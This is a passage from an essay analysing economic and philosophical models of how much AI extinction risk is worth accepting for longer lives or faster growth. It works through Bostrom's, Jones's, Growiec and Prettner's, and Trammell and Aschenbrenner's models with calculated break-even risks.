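*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes this argument from a person-affecting view, counting only effects on existing people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade people that preventing extinction matters because of the vast number of people who could live in the future. In this paper, he compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to a bypass operation for a patient with advanced heart disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. The patient might die on the operating table but has only months to live without surgery. He argues that everyone alive is in a similar position, because about 170,000 people die every day and the rest will die within decades.

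His first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People now have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If superintelligence cures ageing, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07%, and life expectancy becomes 1/0.0007, or around 1,400 years. Launching then increases expected years of life if

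(1 − δ) × 1,400 > 40,

so the break-even risk is 97.1%. If life after the launch is also twice as good, it is 98.6%. In a more modest case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, people gain only 20 years, and the break-even risk falls to 33.3%.

This is the same-units formula with r = 0, so the cutoff for other discount rates is easy to work out:

| Change in life expectancy | No discounting | 1% a year | 3% a year |
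|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 years (Jones) | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 40 to 60 years (Bostrom) | 33% | 24% | 15% |
| 40 to 1,400 years (Bostrom) | 97% | 69% | 44% |

Discounting at 3% cuts the highest figure by more than half. At the 1% rate that Jones uses, the longer lives Bostrom assumes would still justify a 69% risk. The difference between their results therefore comes partly from discounting and partly from Bostrom's much larger gain in years.

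Bostrom writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", and in a note at the top of the online version he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. In reply to a critic, he added that it would be highly misleading to say the first model shows that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model shows only that, under its assumptions, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97%. Most of the paper is about how long to wait before launching, and in many of those models some delay is better than launching immediately.

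### How much longer would people live?

Jones and Bostrom both assume the size of the gain in life expectancy. Jones argues that an AI able to raise growth to 10% would surely produce medical advances too, but offers no evidence that they would halve mortality. Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, and might even let people copy their minds onto computers. His calculation requires the treatments to reach the whole world. A therapy that only rich people could afford would raise average life expectancy by much less.

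Suppose a successful AI has only a 10% chance of extending lives. In Jones's model with γ = 2 and 10% growth, the cutoff falls from 29% to 8%. In Bostrom's model, a 10% chance of living 1,400 years still justifies a risk of 77% without discounting, but only 7% at a discount rate of 3%. A small chance of radical life extension therefore outweighs a large risk of death only if we give nearly full weight to years that are centuries away.

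The argument also assumes that the thousandth year of life is worth as much as the fiftieth. Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. In a later model he lets each extra year count for slightly less, using a curvature of 0.26 from health economics research. (This curvature applies to years of life, whereas γ applies to consumption.) With fixed lifespans of 40 and 1,400 years, this lowers the break-even risk only from 97% to 93%. But the same curvature implies that someone would accept a 40% chance of dying now in order to double their remaining life. For anyone who would refuse that gamble, the curvature should be higher and the break-even risk lower.

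A more extreme view is that people gain little from living past about seventy. Bostrom answers that old age now often brings illness, loneliness and pain, which superintelligence would probably remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value staying alive, but much weaker evidence about what anyone would risk for an extra thousand years.

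### People who are not yet born

In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström objects most strongly to Bostrom leaving out future generations. He calls Bostrom's statement that he is only taking the person-affecting view a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish an argument for speed and then disown the conclusion when challenged. Häggström also points out that many living people, himself included, care about future generations, so a calculation that ignores this concern misdescribes even their interests.

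In replies to other critics, Bostrom has said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it could be part of a more plausible view and is worth working out separately. He has also defended it by arguing that governments act more in line with it than with equal concern for all future people. Governments spend far more on services for current citizens than on nuclear waste or climate change, and they leave large debts to later generations.

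That comparison shows that governments give future people less weight, but not that they give them none. Even a modest weight can lower the risk worth accepting. Suppose someone values the survival of humanity after their own death as much as the 40 years they have left, and thinks humanity's future would be equally good with or without AI. Without discounting, their break-even risk falls only from 97% to 94%, because 1,400 years of personal life outweighs almost everything else. With 3% discounting, it falls from 44% to 28%, or to 7% if they value humanity's survival ten times as much as their own remaining life.

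Häggström also faults Bostrom for not discussing consent, and thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. This is a weakness in the surgery comparison, because a heart patient chooses for themselves, and if the operation fails, everyone else goes on living. People would also disagree about how much risk to accept from AI. At a discount rate of 3%, someone with 10 years left would accept a risk of up to 76% for the longer life Bostrom describes, while someone with 60 years left would accept up to 34%. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch.

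Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000. He gives no survey to support this guess, but Bostrom's models don't measure people's willingness to take the gamble either. They calculate what would maximize expected welfare, which may not be what many people want.

### Extinction and separate deaths

In the models, extinction also counts as no worse than the same number of separate deaths. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk of doom can be read more generally as the share of humanity expected to die at launch. One commenter pointed out that, under the first model, it would then be acceptable to kill 97% of people for certain if the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. The commenter thought almost everyone would find this appalling, and argued that a 97% chance of extinction is worse still, because it would probably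 leave no one to carry on.

Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. He also noted that the lottery would give some people very long lives and kill the rest, which is bad for anyone who cares about equal outcomes. Both are reasons to dislike the lottery, but neither answers the second half of the objection, because the 3% of humanity who survived would still be about 240 million people, who could have children and rebuild.

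The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner show when this difference matters in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), which compares a selfish individual with a family that cares about its descendants. The selfish individual adds the yearly risk of ordinary death to the yearly risk of extinction and cares only about the total. For the family, births make up for ordinary deaths, but nothing makes up for extinction. If births exactly replace deaths, the family discounts the future only for the risk of extinction.

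Jones's claim about units holds for people who care only about their own survival. It fails for a family that sees its children as replacing those who die, because more births could provide everything such a family would gain from halving ordinary mortality. Most people are probably somewhere in between. They want to live longer and would not see a new baby as full compensation for their own death, but they would see the end of their family, and of everyone else's, as a further loss.

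### A planner who accepts almost no risk

In a separate paper, *The Economics of p(doom)*, the same economists (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reach much lower cutoffs than Jones. They suppose that AI raises annual growth from 1.75% to 30% but does not lengthen lives. With a discount rate of 3%, their planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of up to 45% with log utility. The limit falls to 0.28% with γ = 1.5, a value they consider realistic, and to about 0.001% with γ = 2.

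Curvature explains only part of this gap. Jones sets v at 6 today. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. This makes a year of life extremely valuable when γ is above 1. The last column of the next table keeps Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates but uses Jones's value of a year of life.

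| Curvature γ | Growiec and Prettner's cutoff | Value of a year of life their results imply (v) | Cutoff if v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | about 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | about 47,000 | 8% |

Nobody accepts wages or makes purchases as if a year of life were worth 430 years of consumption, let alone 47,000. If the value is set closer to what people's choices imply, a planner with γ above 1 is still much more cautious than one with log utility, but would accept a risk of several percent in exchange for growth this fast.

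Growiec and Prettner briefly discuss lower mortality. They agree that AI would always be more attractive if it reduced other extinction risks, such as pandemics and nuclear war, and they treat this as equivalent to Jones's case. They argue that the benefit would be small, because humanity would probably survive for at least a few hundred thousand years if it faced only natural risks. But Jones's result comes from ordinary deaths, mostly from disease and old age. At 1% a year, such a death is thousands of times more likely for any one person than death in a natural extinction.

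When a planner trades years of life for years of life, the value of a year cancels out, so even a very cautious planner would accept some risk from AI in exchange for longer lives. With γ = 2, the planner refuses a risk of 0.002% in exchange for 30% growth. But if the model included ordinary mortality of 1% and AI cut it in half, the same planner would accept a risk of about 12.5%.

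## The case that a longer-lived society should accept less risk

In Jones's model, society decides about AI only once. If the gamble succeeds, mortality halves and people live for 200 years on average. A real society would face further decisions, perhaps including one about a more powerful AI with its own chance of killing everyone. Some people who debate AI expect longer lives to make society more careful about such decisions. They argue that someone who could live for centuries has much more to lose than someone who will die of old age in a few decades.

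Applying Jones's formula a second time gives a more cautious answer in many cases, mostly because people who already have long lives have less to gain from another AI. Having more life to lose makes only a small difference.

### The second gamble

Suppose the first AI worked, mortality is now 0.5% a year, and growth has returned to 2%. A second AI would raise growth to 10% but leave mortality unchanged, and launching it carries a one-time risk of extinction. The other values are Jones's: γ = 2, v = 6, and a discount rate of 1% after subtracting births. Jones does not analyse a second AI, so the cutoffs here are new calculations using Jones's formula.

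With γ = 2, welfare per person is

U = 7/(r + m) − 1/[c·(r + m + g)],

where c is consumption at the time of the decision, as a multiple of today's. If consumption is still at today's level, welfare without the second AI is 7/0.015 − 1/0.035, or 466.7 − 28.6 = 438.1. With the second AI it is 7/0.015 − 1/0.115, or 466.7 − 8.7 = 458.0. The cutoff is 1 − 438.1/458.0, which is 4.3%.

The same planner would have accepted a risk of up to 29.0% for the first AI. The next table includes two more cases that help explain the drop.

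| What AI offers | Welfare without it | Welfare with it | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth and half the mortality, when people live 100 years | 325.0 | 458.0 | 29.0% |
| 10% growth only, when people live 100 years | 325.0 | 341.7 | 4.9% |
| 10% growth only, when people live 200 years | 438.1 | 458.0 | 4.3% |
| 10% growth only, when people live 200 years and consume twice as much | 452.4 | 462.3 | 2.1% |

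### A benefit people already have

About 24 of the 25 percentage points in the drop from 29.0% to 4.3% are due to the second AI not lengthening anyone's life. A society with 100-year lives would also accept at most a 4.9% risk for growth alone. In a 2023 talk summarized by Markus' Academy, a Princeton lecture series, Jones explained that lower mortality turns the choice into "lives vs lives" instead of "lives vs consumption". Once people have the longer lives, the choice is between lives and consumption again.

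The drop is even larger in Bostrom's simplest model, which has no discounting. Its break-even risk is

1 − (q₀/q₁)·(m₁/m₀),

where q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after the launch. When superintelligence cures ageing, m₁ is much smaller than m₀ and the break-even risk is about 97%. But if ordinary medicine has already cured ageing, m₁ equals m₀ and only the quality of life counts. If life after the launch would be no better than before, no risk is worth taking. Bostrom accepts the practical implication that effective anti-ageing treatment from another source could push the best launch date back considerably.

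If life after the launch would be twice as good, however, the same formula still justifies a risk of 50%. Jones's model can't justify a risk that high with γ = 2, because no amount of consumption can raise the utility of a year from 6 to more than 7. Even an immediate jump to infinite consumption, in a society that would otherwise never grow, would be worth a risk of only one in seven. People who already live for centuries could therefore still have reason to gamble if AI would improve their lives in ways that money can't. Neither model contains evidence about how large that improvement would be.

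The calculation also assumes that the first AI lengthened everyone's life. Jones points out that poor people should be more willing than rich people to gamble on AI, because extra consumption is worth more to them. Unequal access to life-extending treatment would divide people much further. Suppose only half the population received the treatment, and the second AI would raise growth to 10% and give the treatment to everyone else. If both groups consumed the same amount, people who already had the treatment would accept a risk of up to 4.3%, and those still waiting would accept up to 29.0%. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare would accept up to 16.7%, which is far from either group's limit.

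### Having more life to lose

If AI does not reduce mortality, doubling life expectancy lowers the cutoff only from 4.9% to 4.3%. Even if ordinary death disappeared, the cutoff would fall only to 3.5%.

If people had 200 years left to live instead of 100, they would lose more to extinction but also have twice as long to enjoy AI's benefits. At a discount rate of 1%, the longer life is worth a third more than the shorter one, so the possible loss grows by a third and most of the possible gain grows with it. If AI permanently raised consumption by some percentage, and consumption would otherwise stay constant, the loss and gain would grow by the same proportion, and longer lives would not change the cutoff for acceptable risk.

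They don't quite cancel here because consumption grows by 2% a year even without the AI. The added years come late, when people would be rich anyway, so faster growth adds little to them, while extinction would take all of them away. Jones's formula for an AI that brings infinite consumption makes this easy to see. When mortality stays the same,

δ* = 1/[1 + (γ − 1)·v] × 1/[1 + (γ − 1)·g₀/(r + m)],

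where g₀ is growth without AI. Jones notes that a higher m raises this cutoff, which is the same as saying that longer lives lower it. With γ = 2 and 2% growth, halving mortality takes the cutoff from 7.1% to 6.1%. If g₀ is zero, mortality drops out.

For an AI that raises growth gradually, longer lives can raise the cutoff instead. If consumption would otherwise never grow, doubling the length of lives raises the cutoff for 10% growth from 12.2% to 12.7%, because people live to see more of the growth.

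Discounting also reduces the effect of a longer life. If r is zero, doubling life expectancy lowers the cutoff for 10% growth from 3.5% to 2.2%, and for people who expect to live 1,400 years the cutoff is only 0.4%. So the model gives some support to the idea that long-lived people have too much to lose, but mainly for those who care about distant years almost as much as the present and expect to be rich by then without taking the risk.

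Many people could soon have most of their expected years of life far ahead of them. In *Prudential Longtermism*, the philosophers Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that the far future may matter a great deal to people alive today for purely selfish reasons. If a treatment stopped ageing and the yearly risk of death stayed at 0.13%, the rate for 30-year-old Americans in 2019, life expectancy would be about 770 years, with a 27% chance of living at least another thousand years. Gustafsson and Kosonen calculate that a 30-year-old who gives such a treatment more than an 8% chance of working should expect to live more years after the next century than during it.

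This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only future generations have a large stake in humanity's survival. Whether it is also a reason to refuse a particular AI depends on how the AI's benefit grows with the length of life. If the benefit is a single bonus of fixed size, people with longer lives should accept less risk. With constant consumption and a discount rate of 1%, a remaining life of 100 years is worth 300 years' consumption, and one of 200 years is worth 400. A small bonus that would justify a 0.4% risk of extinction for the first person would therefore justify only 0.3% for the second. Permanently faster growth is different, because people who live longer have more years to benefit from it.

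### Being richer

Wealth has a much larger effect. At 10% growth, consumption doubles in about seven years. With γ = 2, this halves the gap between people's utility and its ceiling, so faster growth can add only half as much. Setting c = 2 in the formula, welfare is 466.7 − 14.3 = 452.4 without the second AI and 466.7 − 4.3 = 462.3 with it, so the cutoff is 2.1%. The order of the changes makes little difference. Doubling consumption while people still live 100 years lowers the cutoff from 4.9% to 2.4%, and then doubling their lifespan lowers it to 2.1%.

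If consumption has risen tenfold, which takes 23 years at 10% growth, the cutoff is 0.4%. *Life and Growth* describes this mechanism, in which greater wealth makes a society more cautious. A long-lived society will probably also be rich, so people may attribute its caution to long life when most of it comes from wealth.

The effects of both changes depend on γ:

| Curvature γ | People live 100 years | People live 200 years | People live 200 years and consume twice as much |
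|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35.0% | 40.3% | 38.0% |
| 1.5 | 10.3% | 9.8% | 6.8% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% |

These cutoffs all assume an AI that raises growth to 10% and does not reduce mortality. With almost logarithmic utility, longer lives make people accept more risk, because consumption keeps adding to their well-being and they have longer to benefit. Even after their consumption doubles, they accept more risk than people with today's incomes and 100-year lives. The case for caution therefore depends on γ being clearly above 1. Growiec and Prettner find a similar divide when extinction risk builds up as consumption grows. Their planner tolerates very little risk when γ is above 1, however much AI speeds up growth. At or below 1, the planner tolerates much more risk, and the tolerable level rises with faster growth.

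The assumption that growth returns to 2% makes the second AI look more beneficial. If the first AI had permanently raised growth to 10%, the second could add much less. Even infinite consumption would then justify a risk of only 1.9% with γ = 2, or 0.9% once consumption had doubled.

### If AI can halve mortality again

A second AI might also lengthen lives. If it raises growth to 10% and cuts mortality from 0.5% to 0.25%, life expectancy rises from 200 to 400 years. Welfare is then 7/0.0125 − 1/0.1125 = 551.1, compared with 438.1 without the AI, so the cutoff is 1 − 438.1/551.1, or 20.5%. Wealth makes little difference in this case, because the cutoff is still 18.6% if consumption has doubled.

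A society that was willing to accept a 29% risk for its first longevity gain should therefore accept about 20% for its second. That is more cautious, but still far above the 4.3% that applies to growth alone. Anyone who expects a long-lived society to stop taking such risks has to explain why AI could not extend lives further.

Without discounting, caution need not increase at all. The same-units formula then gives a cutoff of one half for every halving, whatever mortality was before:

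| Change in life expectancy | No discounting | 1% a year | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 years | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 200 to 400 years | 50% | 16.7% | 7.1% |
| 400 to 800 years | 50% | 10% | 3.8% |
| 800 to 1,600 years | 50% | 5.6% | 2.0% |
| Total risk if society accepts all four at the cutoff | 94% | 47% | 23% |

Jones's September 2023 draft includes a version of the constant-births example in which the world lasts 10,000 years. Ignoring consumption growth, halving mortality from 1% then justifies a risk of 49.5%, slightly below one half because the population takes time to grow. Halving mortality again, to 0.25%, with 10,000 years still ahead, would justify a risk of 49.0%.

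Repeating such gambles almost certainly leads to disaster. Suppose each halving carries a 40% risk, which is below the undiscounted cutoff. After ten of them, life expectancy is 102,400 years, but the chance that anyone is still alive is 0.6%. Expected years of life still rise from 100 to about 620, so a planner who maximizes them would accept every gamble.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates this problem with a story in which the devil visits someone who has a ticket for one more year of life. He offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with a probability 0.1% lower, and so on. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 trades the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living through the night. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed a similar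 case from an argument by Wei Dai (steven0461 and Yudkowsky, *Lifespan Dilemma*). In *The Lifespan Dilemma*, each offer lowers the chance of survival by a millionth in exchange for a life so much longer that ordinary notation can hardly express it.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory recommends giving up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough gain. A timid theory sometimes permits turning down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A non-transitive theory denies that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

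A planner who counts every year equally is reckless, while one who discounts future years at a constant rate is timid. At a discount rate of 1% a year, an endless life is worth only 100 undiscounted years, and a life expectancy of 100 years is worth 50. Longevity gains can therefore at most double the value of that life, so the planner would never accept a combined risk above 50%, however many gambles were offered. (In general, the limit is m₀/(r + m₀), where r is the discount rate and m₀ is the initial mortality rate.) But at the same discount rate, someone expecting to live 10,000 years would refuse a 1% risk in exchange for living forever. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity implausible for many kinds of goods, and doubt that the value of additional happy years has an upper limit.

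Discounting is also an awkward basis for the claim that long-lived people should be careful because they have so much to lose. The cutoff falls with each halving because the added years are further away and the planner cares less about them. Someone who valued the eighth century of life as much as the first would have more to lose, but also more to gain from a ninth.

Reducing the value of later years more mildly doesn't make a longer-lived society more cautious. With the curvature of 0.26 in Bostrom's later model, the tenth doubling of remaining lifespan justifies a risk of up to 40%, the same as the first. The acceptable risk falls with each doubling only if the value of extra years levels off much faster.

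Some people's preferences suggest accepting less risk, even when the possible reward is a far longer life. An economics blogger at Econlib (2008) imagined a gamble that would end in either instant, painless death or living forever at one's current age. Expected utility seemed to favour the gamble even with a tiny chance of success, but the blogger would have been unenthusiastic at 50%, even on purely selfish grounds. For someone with 40 years left, being indifferent at 50% would match a discount rate of 2.5%. One reader replied that they would take the gamble at very low odds of success, so not everyone shares this reluctance.

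Even if people would accept the same risk for each halving, those with longer lives would want many more years in return. In the full model with γ = 2 and 10% growth, a society whose members live for 100 years would accept a 10% risk of extinction if life expectancy also rose by 12 years. A society whose members live for 200 years would need a rise of 42 years. A cure that adds a fixed number of years is worth less risk to people who already have long lives, because those years are a smaller proportion of their lives.

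Mortality may also become harder to halve. Four halvings would take it from 1% to about 0.06%, roughly what Bostrom expects from a cure for ageing. Most of the remaining deaths would have external causes such as accidents, so another halving would need safer roads or fewer suicides as well as better medicine. A superintelligence might achieve that too, but someone arguing for a fifth gamble can't assume that ageing is still left to cure.

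### Ordinary deaths and extinction

Longer lives also change how a society should divide its safety budget. The best level of ordinary safety spending depends on what Jones calls a race between falling deaths, which reduce the benefit of spending more, and the rising value of each life, which increases it. But a fall in deaths from causes such as heart disease doesn't reduce the harm from a catastrophe that kills everyone.

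In a population of 8 billion with annual mortality of 1%, 80 million people die each year. A medical programme that prevents 1% of those deaths saves 800,000 lives a year. A safety measure that lowers a one-time extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points also saves 800,000 lives in expectation. If mortality falls to 0.5%, the medical programme saves only 400,000 lives a year, but the safety measure still saves 800,000 in expectation. At a discount rate of 1%, each of those lives is also worth a third more than before, because it is expected to last longer.

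| What the programme is worth, relative to consumption | People live 100 years | People live 200 years | People live 200 years and consume twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing 1% of a year's ordinary deaths | 1 | 0.67 | 1.44 |
| Lowering extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points | 1 | 1.33 | 2.89 |

(These figures use γ = 2 and hold consumption constant after the decision.)

Longer lives by themselves are a reason to spend less on ordinary safety and more on preventing extinction, while greater wealth is a reason to spend more on both. People who live for centuries may therefore be right to spend a smaller share of their income on hospitals and much more on making AI safe, so the size of their health budget would be a poor guide to how they should treat extinction risk.

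The comparison so far treats extinction risk as a one-time risk at launch. An AI might instead bring a small risk every year it is in use. Jones notes that a person's chance of surviving then depends only on the sum of ordinary mortality and extinction risk. Suppose a technology halves mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year but adds a yearly extinction risk. With consumption constant, it is worth using if the added risk is below 0.5% a year. The next halving, from 0.5% to 0.25%, would justify at most 0.25% a year of added risk, and the one after that at most 0.125%.

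These limits are the same at every discount rate, so even a planner who would accept a 50% risk at launch for each halving should become stricter about risks that continue. An extinction risk of 0.1% a year would cut a life expectancy of 100 years to 91, and one of 1,400 years to 583. For continuing risks, the argument that long-lived people have more to lose works well even if they are no richer.

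### Accepting one gamble and refusing the next

Critics could accuse a society of hypocrisy if it risked extinction to get longer lives and then refused the same risk for something else. The numbers show why it need not be. Suppose one AI would halve mortality and leave growth at 2%, another would raise growth to 10% and leave mortality unchanged, and each has a 10% chance of killing everyone. A planner with γ = 2 could choose any of four plans at the start:

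| Plan | Chance of survival | Welfare if people survive | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use neither AI | 100% | 325.0 | 325.0 |
| Use only the growth AI | 90% | 341.7 | 307.5 |
| Use only the longevity AI | 90% | 438.1 | 394.3 |
| Use both | 81% | 458.0 | 371.0 |

The best plan is to use the longevity AI and refuse the growth AI. After the first gamble succeeds, the planner has 438.1 for certain if it stops and an expected 412.2 if it takes another 10% risk, so it stops, as it planned to. Its values don't change. Bostrom's heart patient could just as reasonably have the bypass and then refuse an equally dangerous operation on a bad knee.

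Some reasons for refusing the second gamble would be inconsistent with accepting the first. Someone who says that a 10% risk of extinction is always unacceptable should have refused the first as well. If someone gives every year of life equal weight and accepted a 40% risk to double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, they can't refuse the same risk to double it again to 400 just because life is now longer. They would need another reason, such as a discount rate, an upper limit on the value of a long life, or concern for the people who would otherwise be born later.

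The plan also depends on society being able to stop after the first gamble. If companies or governments would launch the growth AI anyway once the longevity AI had succeeded, winning the first gamble would be worth 412.2 instead of 438.1, and the highest acceptable risk for the longevity AI would fall from 25.8% to 21.2%. The acceptable risk would fall further if more launches were certain to follow. A society that doubts its ability to refuse later gambles should therefore be more careful about the first, even if it would give everybody another hundred years.

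## The case that faster growth brings safety sooner

A society that refuses a second AI still faces dangers from nuclear weapons, engineered viruses, and the first AI. Jones's models leave such dangers out, so a society in them is safe once it stops taking new risks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, included these dangers in a model and concluded that a society may do best to get rich quickly. He writes in *The Risks of Stagnation* that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". Like Jones, he assumes that people value safety more as they get richer, so a society that grows faster will start paying for protection sooner.

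### From two sectors to one choice

Aschenbrenner (2019) first set out the argument in a draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, and Aschenbrenner (2020) kept the main results in the working paper. The model takes Jones's economy, with one sector for consumption and one for safety, and makes consumption itself dangerous. The danger is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. Its yearly risk, λ, is

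λ = k·C^ε·H^(−β),

where C is total consumption, H is the total quantity of safety goods and k is a constant. The exponent ε measures how strongly consumption raises the risk, and β measures how strongly safety goods lower it. Totals matter here, rather than amounts per person, because the chance of a nuclear winter depends on how many warheads exist altogether.

If both sectors double in size, the risk changes by a factor of 2^(ε−β). When ε is below β, growth makes the world safer even if the share of people working on safety never changes. When ε is somewhat above β, risk keeps rising if that share stays fixed, but a society can still survive by moving people into safety work as life becomes more valuable to them. When ε is far above β, Aschenbrenner finds that no such shift is fast enough to prevent eventual catastrophe.

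Nobody has measured these exponents for extinction. In *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, Alex Holness-Tofts and a co-author, who consulted the economist Philip Trammell, conclude that the model should change people's views only a little. The exponents might change as safety technology matures, or as society switches to less dangerous goods. The two writers also report that Trammell had built an alternative model in which growth doesn't depend on population. In that model, catastrophe was no longer inevitable when ε was far above β, unless γ was too small.

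Trammell supervised the original paper and later became its co-author. In the December 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) replace the two sectors with a single choice about how much consumption to give up for safety. The equations and simulation below come from that version. In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

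### Why standing still is dangerous

Suppose first that there is no safety policy and that the yearly risk, λ, depends only on how advanced technology is. Each level of technology then contributes its yearly risk multiplied by the number of years society spends at that level. The sum of these contributions is the cumulative risk, X, and the chance of surviving every level is e^(−X).

Suppose society must pass through four stages before it is completely safe, with yearly risks of 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5% and 0.2%. If each stage lasts 25 years, X is 25 × 1.1%, or 0.275, and the chance of survival is 76%. If progress is twice as fast, X halves and the chance rises to 87%. But the most dangerous stage would arrive after 25 years instead of 50, so people could easily conclude that speed was making them less safe. A society that stopped at the first stage would keep its yearly risk at 0.1%, the lowest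 of the four. After 275 years, though, it would have accumulated as much risk as if it had passed through all four stages at the original speed, and it would never become completely safe.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the same point with a thought experiment about sending the world back to 1924. The yearly risk may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again. If the world were sent back enough times, one of those standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

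If advanced technology never becomes safe enough, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed of progress. Faster progress therefore either raises the chance of surviving indefinitely or leaves it at zero. Faster progress can still make the catastrophe happen sooner, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge in their January 2025 slides that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow down.

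### The existential risk Kuznets curve

So far, nothing in the argument explains why later technology should be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's explanation is that richer societies choose to make it safer. Let A be the most that society could consume, which grows at a rate g, and let x be the share it actually consumes. It gives up the rest for safety, by banning dangerous products or by paying for protection such as pandemic monitoring. The yearly risk is now

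λ = k·A^a·x^b.

The exponent a is positive, so advances in technology raise risk if policy doesn't change. The exponent b is above 1, so each further sacrifice reduces risk by less than the one before. b must also be larger than a. Replacing x with C/A shows why, since it gives λ = k·A^(a−b)·C^b. If b is larger than a, a society that holds consumption constant and spends all its additional output on safety gets steadily safer. Otherwise, the society can survive only by letting consumption fall towards zero.

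The planner compares a small loss of consumption with a small gain in safety. Giving up 1% of a year's consumption lowers that year's risk by b%. If V is the value of the future as a multiple of a year's consumption, sacrifices become worthwhile once

b·λ·V > 1.

At first λ and V are both low, so the planner consumes everything and the risk rises with technology. Growth raises both until the condition holds, and from then on the planner gives up a growing share of consumption. If γ is above 1, the yearly risk eventually falls at the rate

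g·(b − a)(γ − 1)/(b + γ − 1).

This rise and fall is called the existential risk Kuznets curve, after the environmental Kuznets curve, on which pollution rises as a country industrializes and falls once its people are rich enough to pay for clean air. With γ = 1 the risk also falls, but too slowly to keep X finite, and with γ below 1 it settles at a constant level. Humanity can therefore survive indefinitely in this model only if γ is above 1, and how quickly it becomes safe depends on how far above. The next table uses a = 1, b = 2 and g = 2%.

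| Curvature γ | Long-run yearly fall in risk | Years for the risk to halve | Long-run consumption growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.10% | 730 | 0.95% |
| 1.5 | 0.40% | 170 | 0.80% |
| 2 | 0.67% | 104 | 0.67% |
| 3 | 1.00% | 69 | 0.50% |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the case with γ = 1.5 and a discount rate of 2%. The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They choose the other parameters so that today, 75 years later, a year of life is worth four years' consumption and the risk of catastrophe is about 0.1% a year. In the simulation, the risk peaks at a little under 0.2% a year roughly 25 years from now, and the chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65%.

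More than nine-tenths of the remaining cumulative risk comes after the peak, because the yearly risk then takes about 150 years to halve. A century after the peak, the planner is giving up around 70% of what society could consume. In this model, growth brings safety only if people are willing to give up consumption on that scale.

### What a ten-year leap is worth

Suppose technology suddenly jumps ahead by ten years, making potential consumption 22% higher. Society then skips ten years in which the risk would have risen from 0.1% to 0.12% a year. This lowers X by 0.011 and multiplies the chance of survival by 1.011, raising it from 65% to about 65.7%.

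The gain is small, and it sets a limit on how much danger a source of growth can bring with it. An AI that gave society the same leap but had more than a 1.1% chance of killing everyone at launch would make long-run survival less likely. An AI that immediately removed every other risk of catastrophe would be worth a launch risk of up to 35%, since that is the risk humanity faces without it. (These limits, and the figures for one lifetime that follow, are new calculations with the paper's parameters.)

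For many people alive today, the leap would not make their own lives safer. Someone with 40 years left would skip ten years at today's low risk but spend ten more years near the peak. Their risk of a catastrophe over those 40 years would rise slightly, from about 5.5% to 5.8%. Only people with about a century left would live long enough past the peak to be safer overall. If ageing were cured, many more people would have a selfish reason to want faster growth, at least where the danger comes from technology that already exists.

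### When the danger is in the change itself

The main difficulty was raised by a forum user called riceissa, who commented on Aschenbrenner's post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019) and thought that the risk would drop nearly to zero if growth stopped for a thousand years. Bostrom has compared invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, which destroys civilization. Faster growth means drawing faster, which doesn't change how many of the balls are black, and a society that stops drawing will never find a black one.

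Trammell replied that new experiments do add risk, but probably account for the smaller part of it today. If the current risk is 1% per century, ending growth might lower it only to 0.8%, because most of it comes from existing sources such as nuclear stockpiles and climate instability. Much higher estimates for this century mostly reflect technologies that don't exist yet.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the danger from existing technology state risk and the danger from developing new technology transition risk. A simplified calculation shows how the two determine the safest growth rate. Let state risk be s a year and transition risk be q·g^ζ, where ζ measures how much more dangerous it is to do things quickly. The time needed to cover a given stretch of progress is proportional to 1/g, so the total risk along the way is proportional to

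s/g + q·g^(ζ−1).

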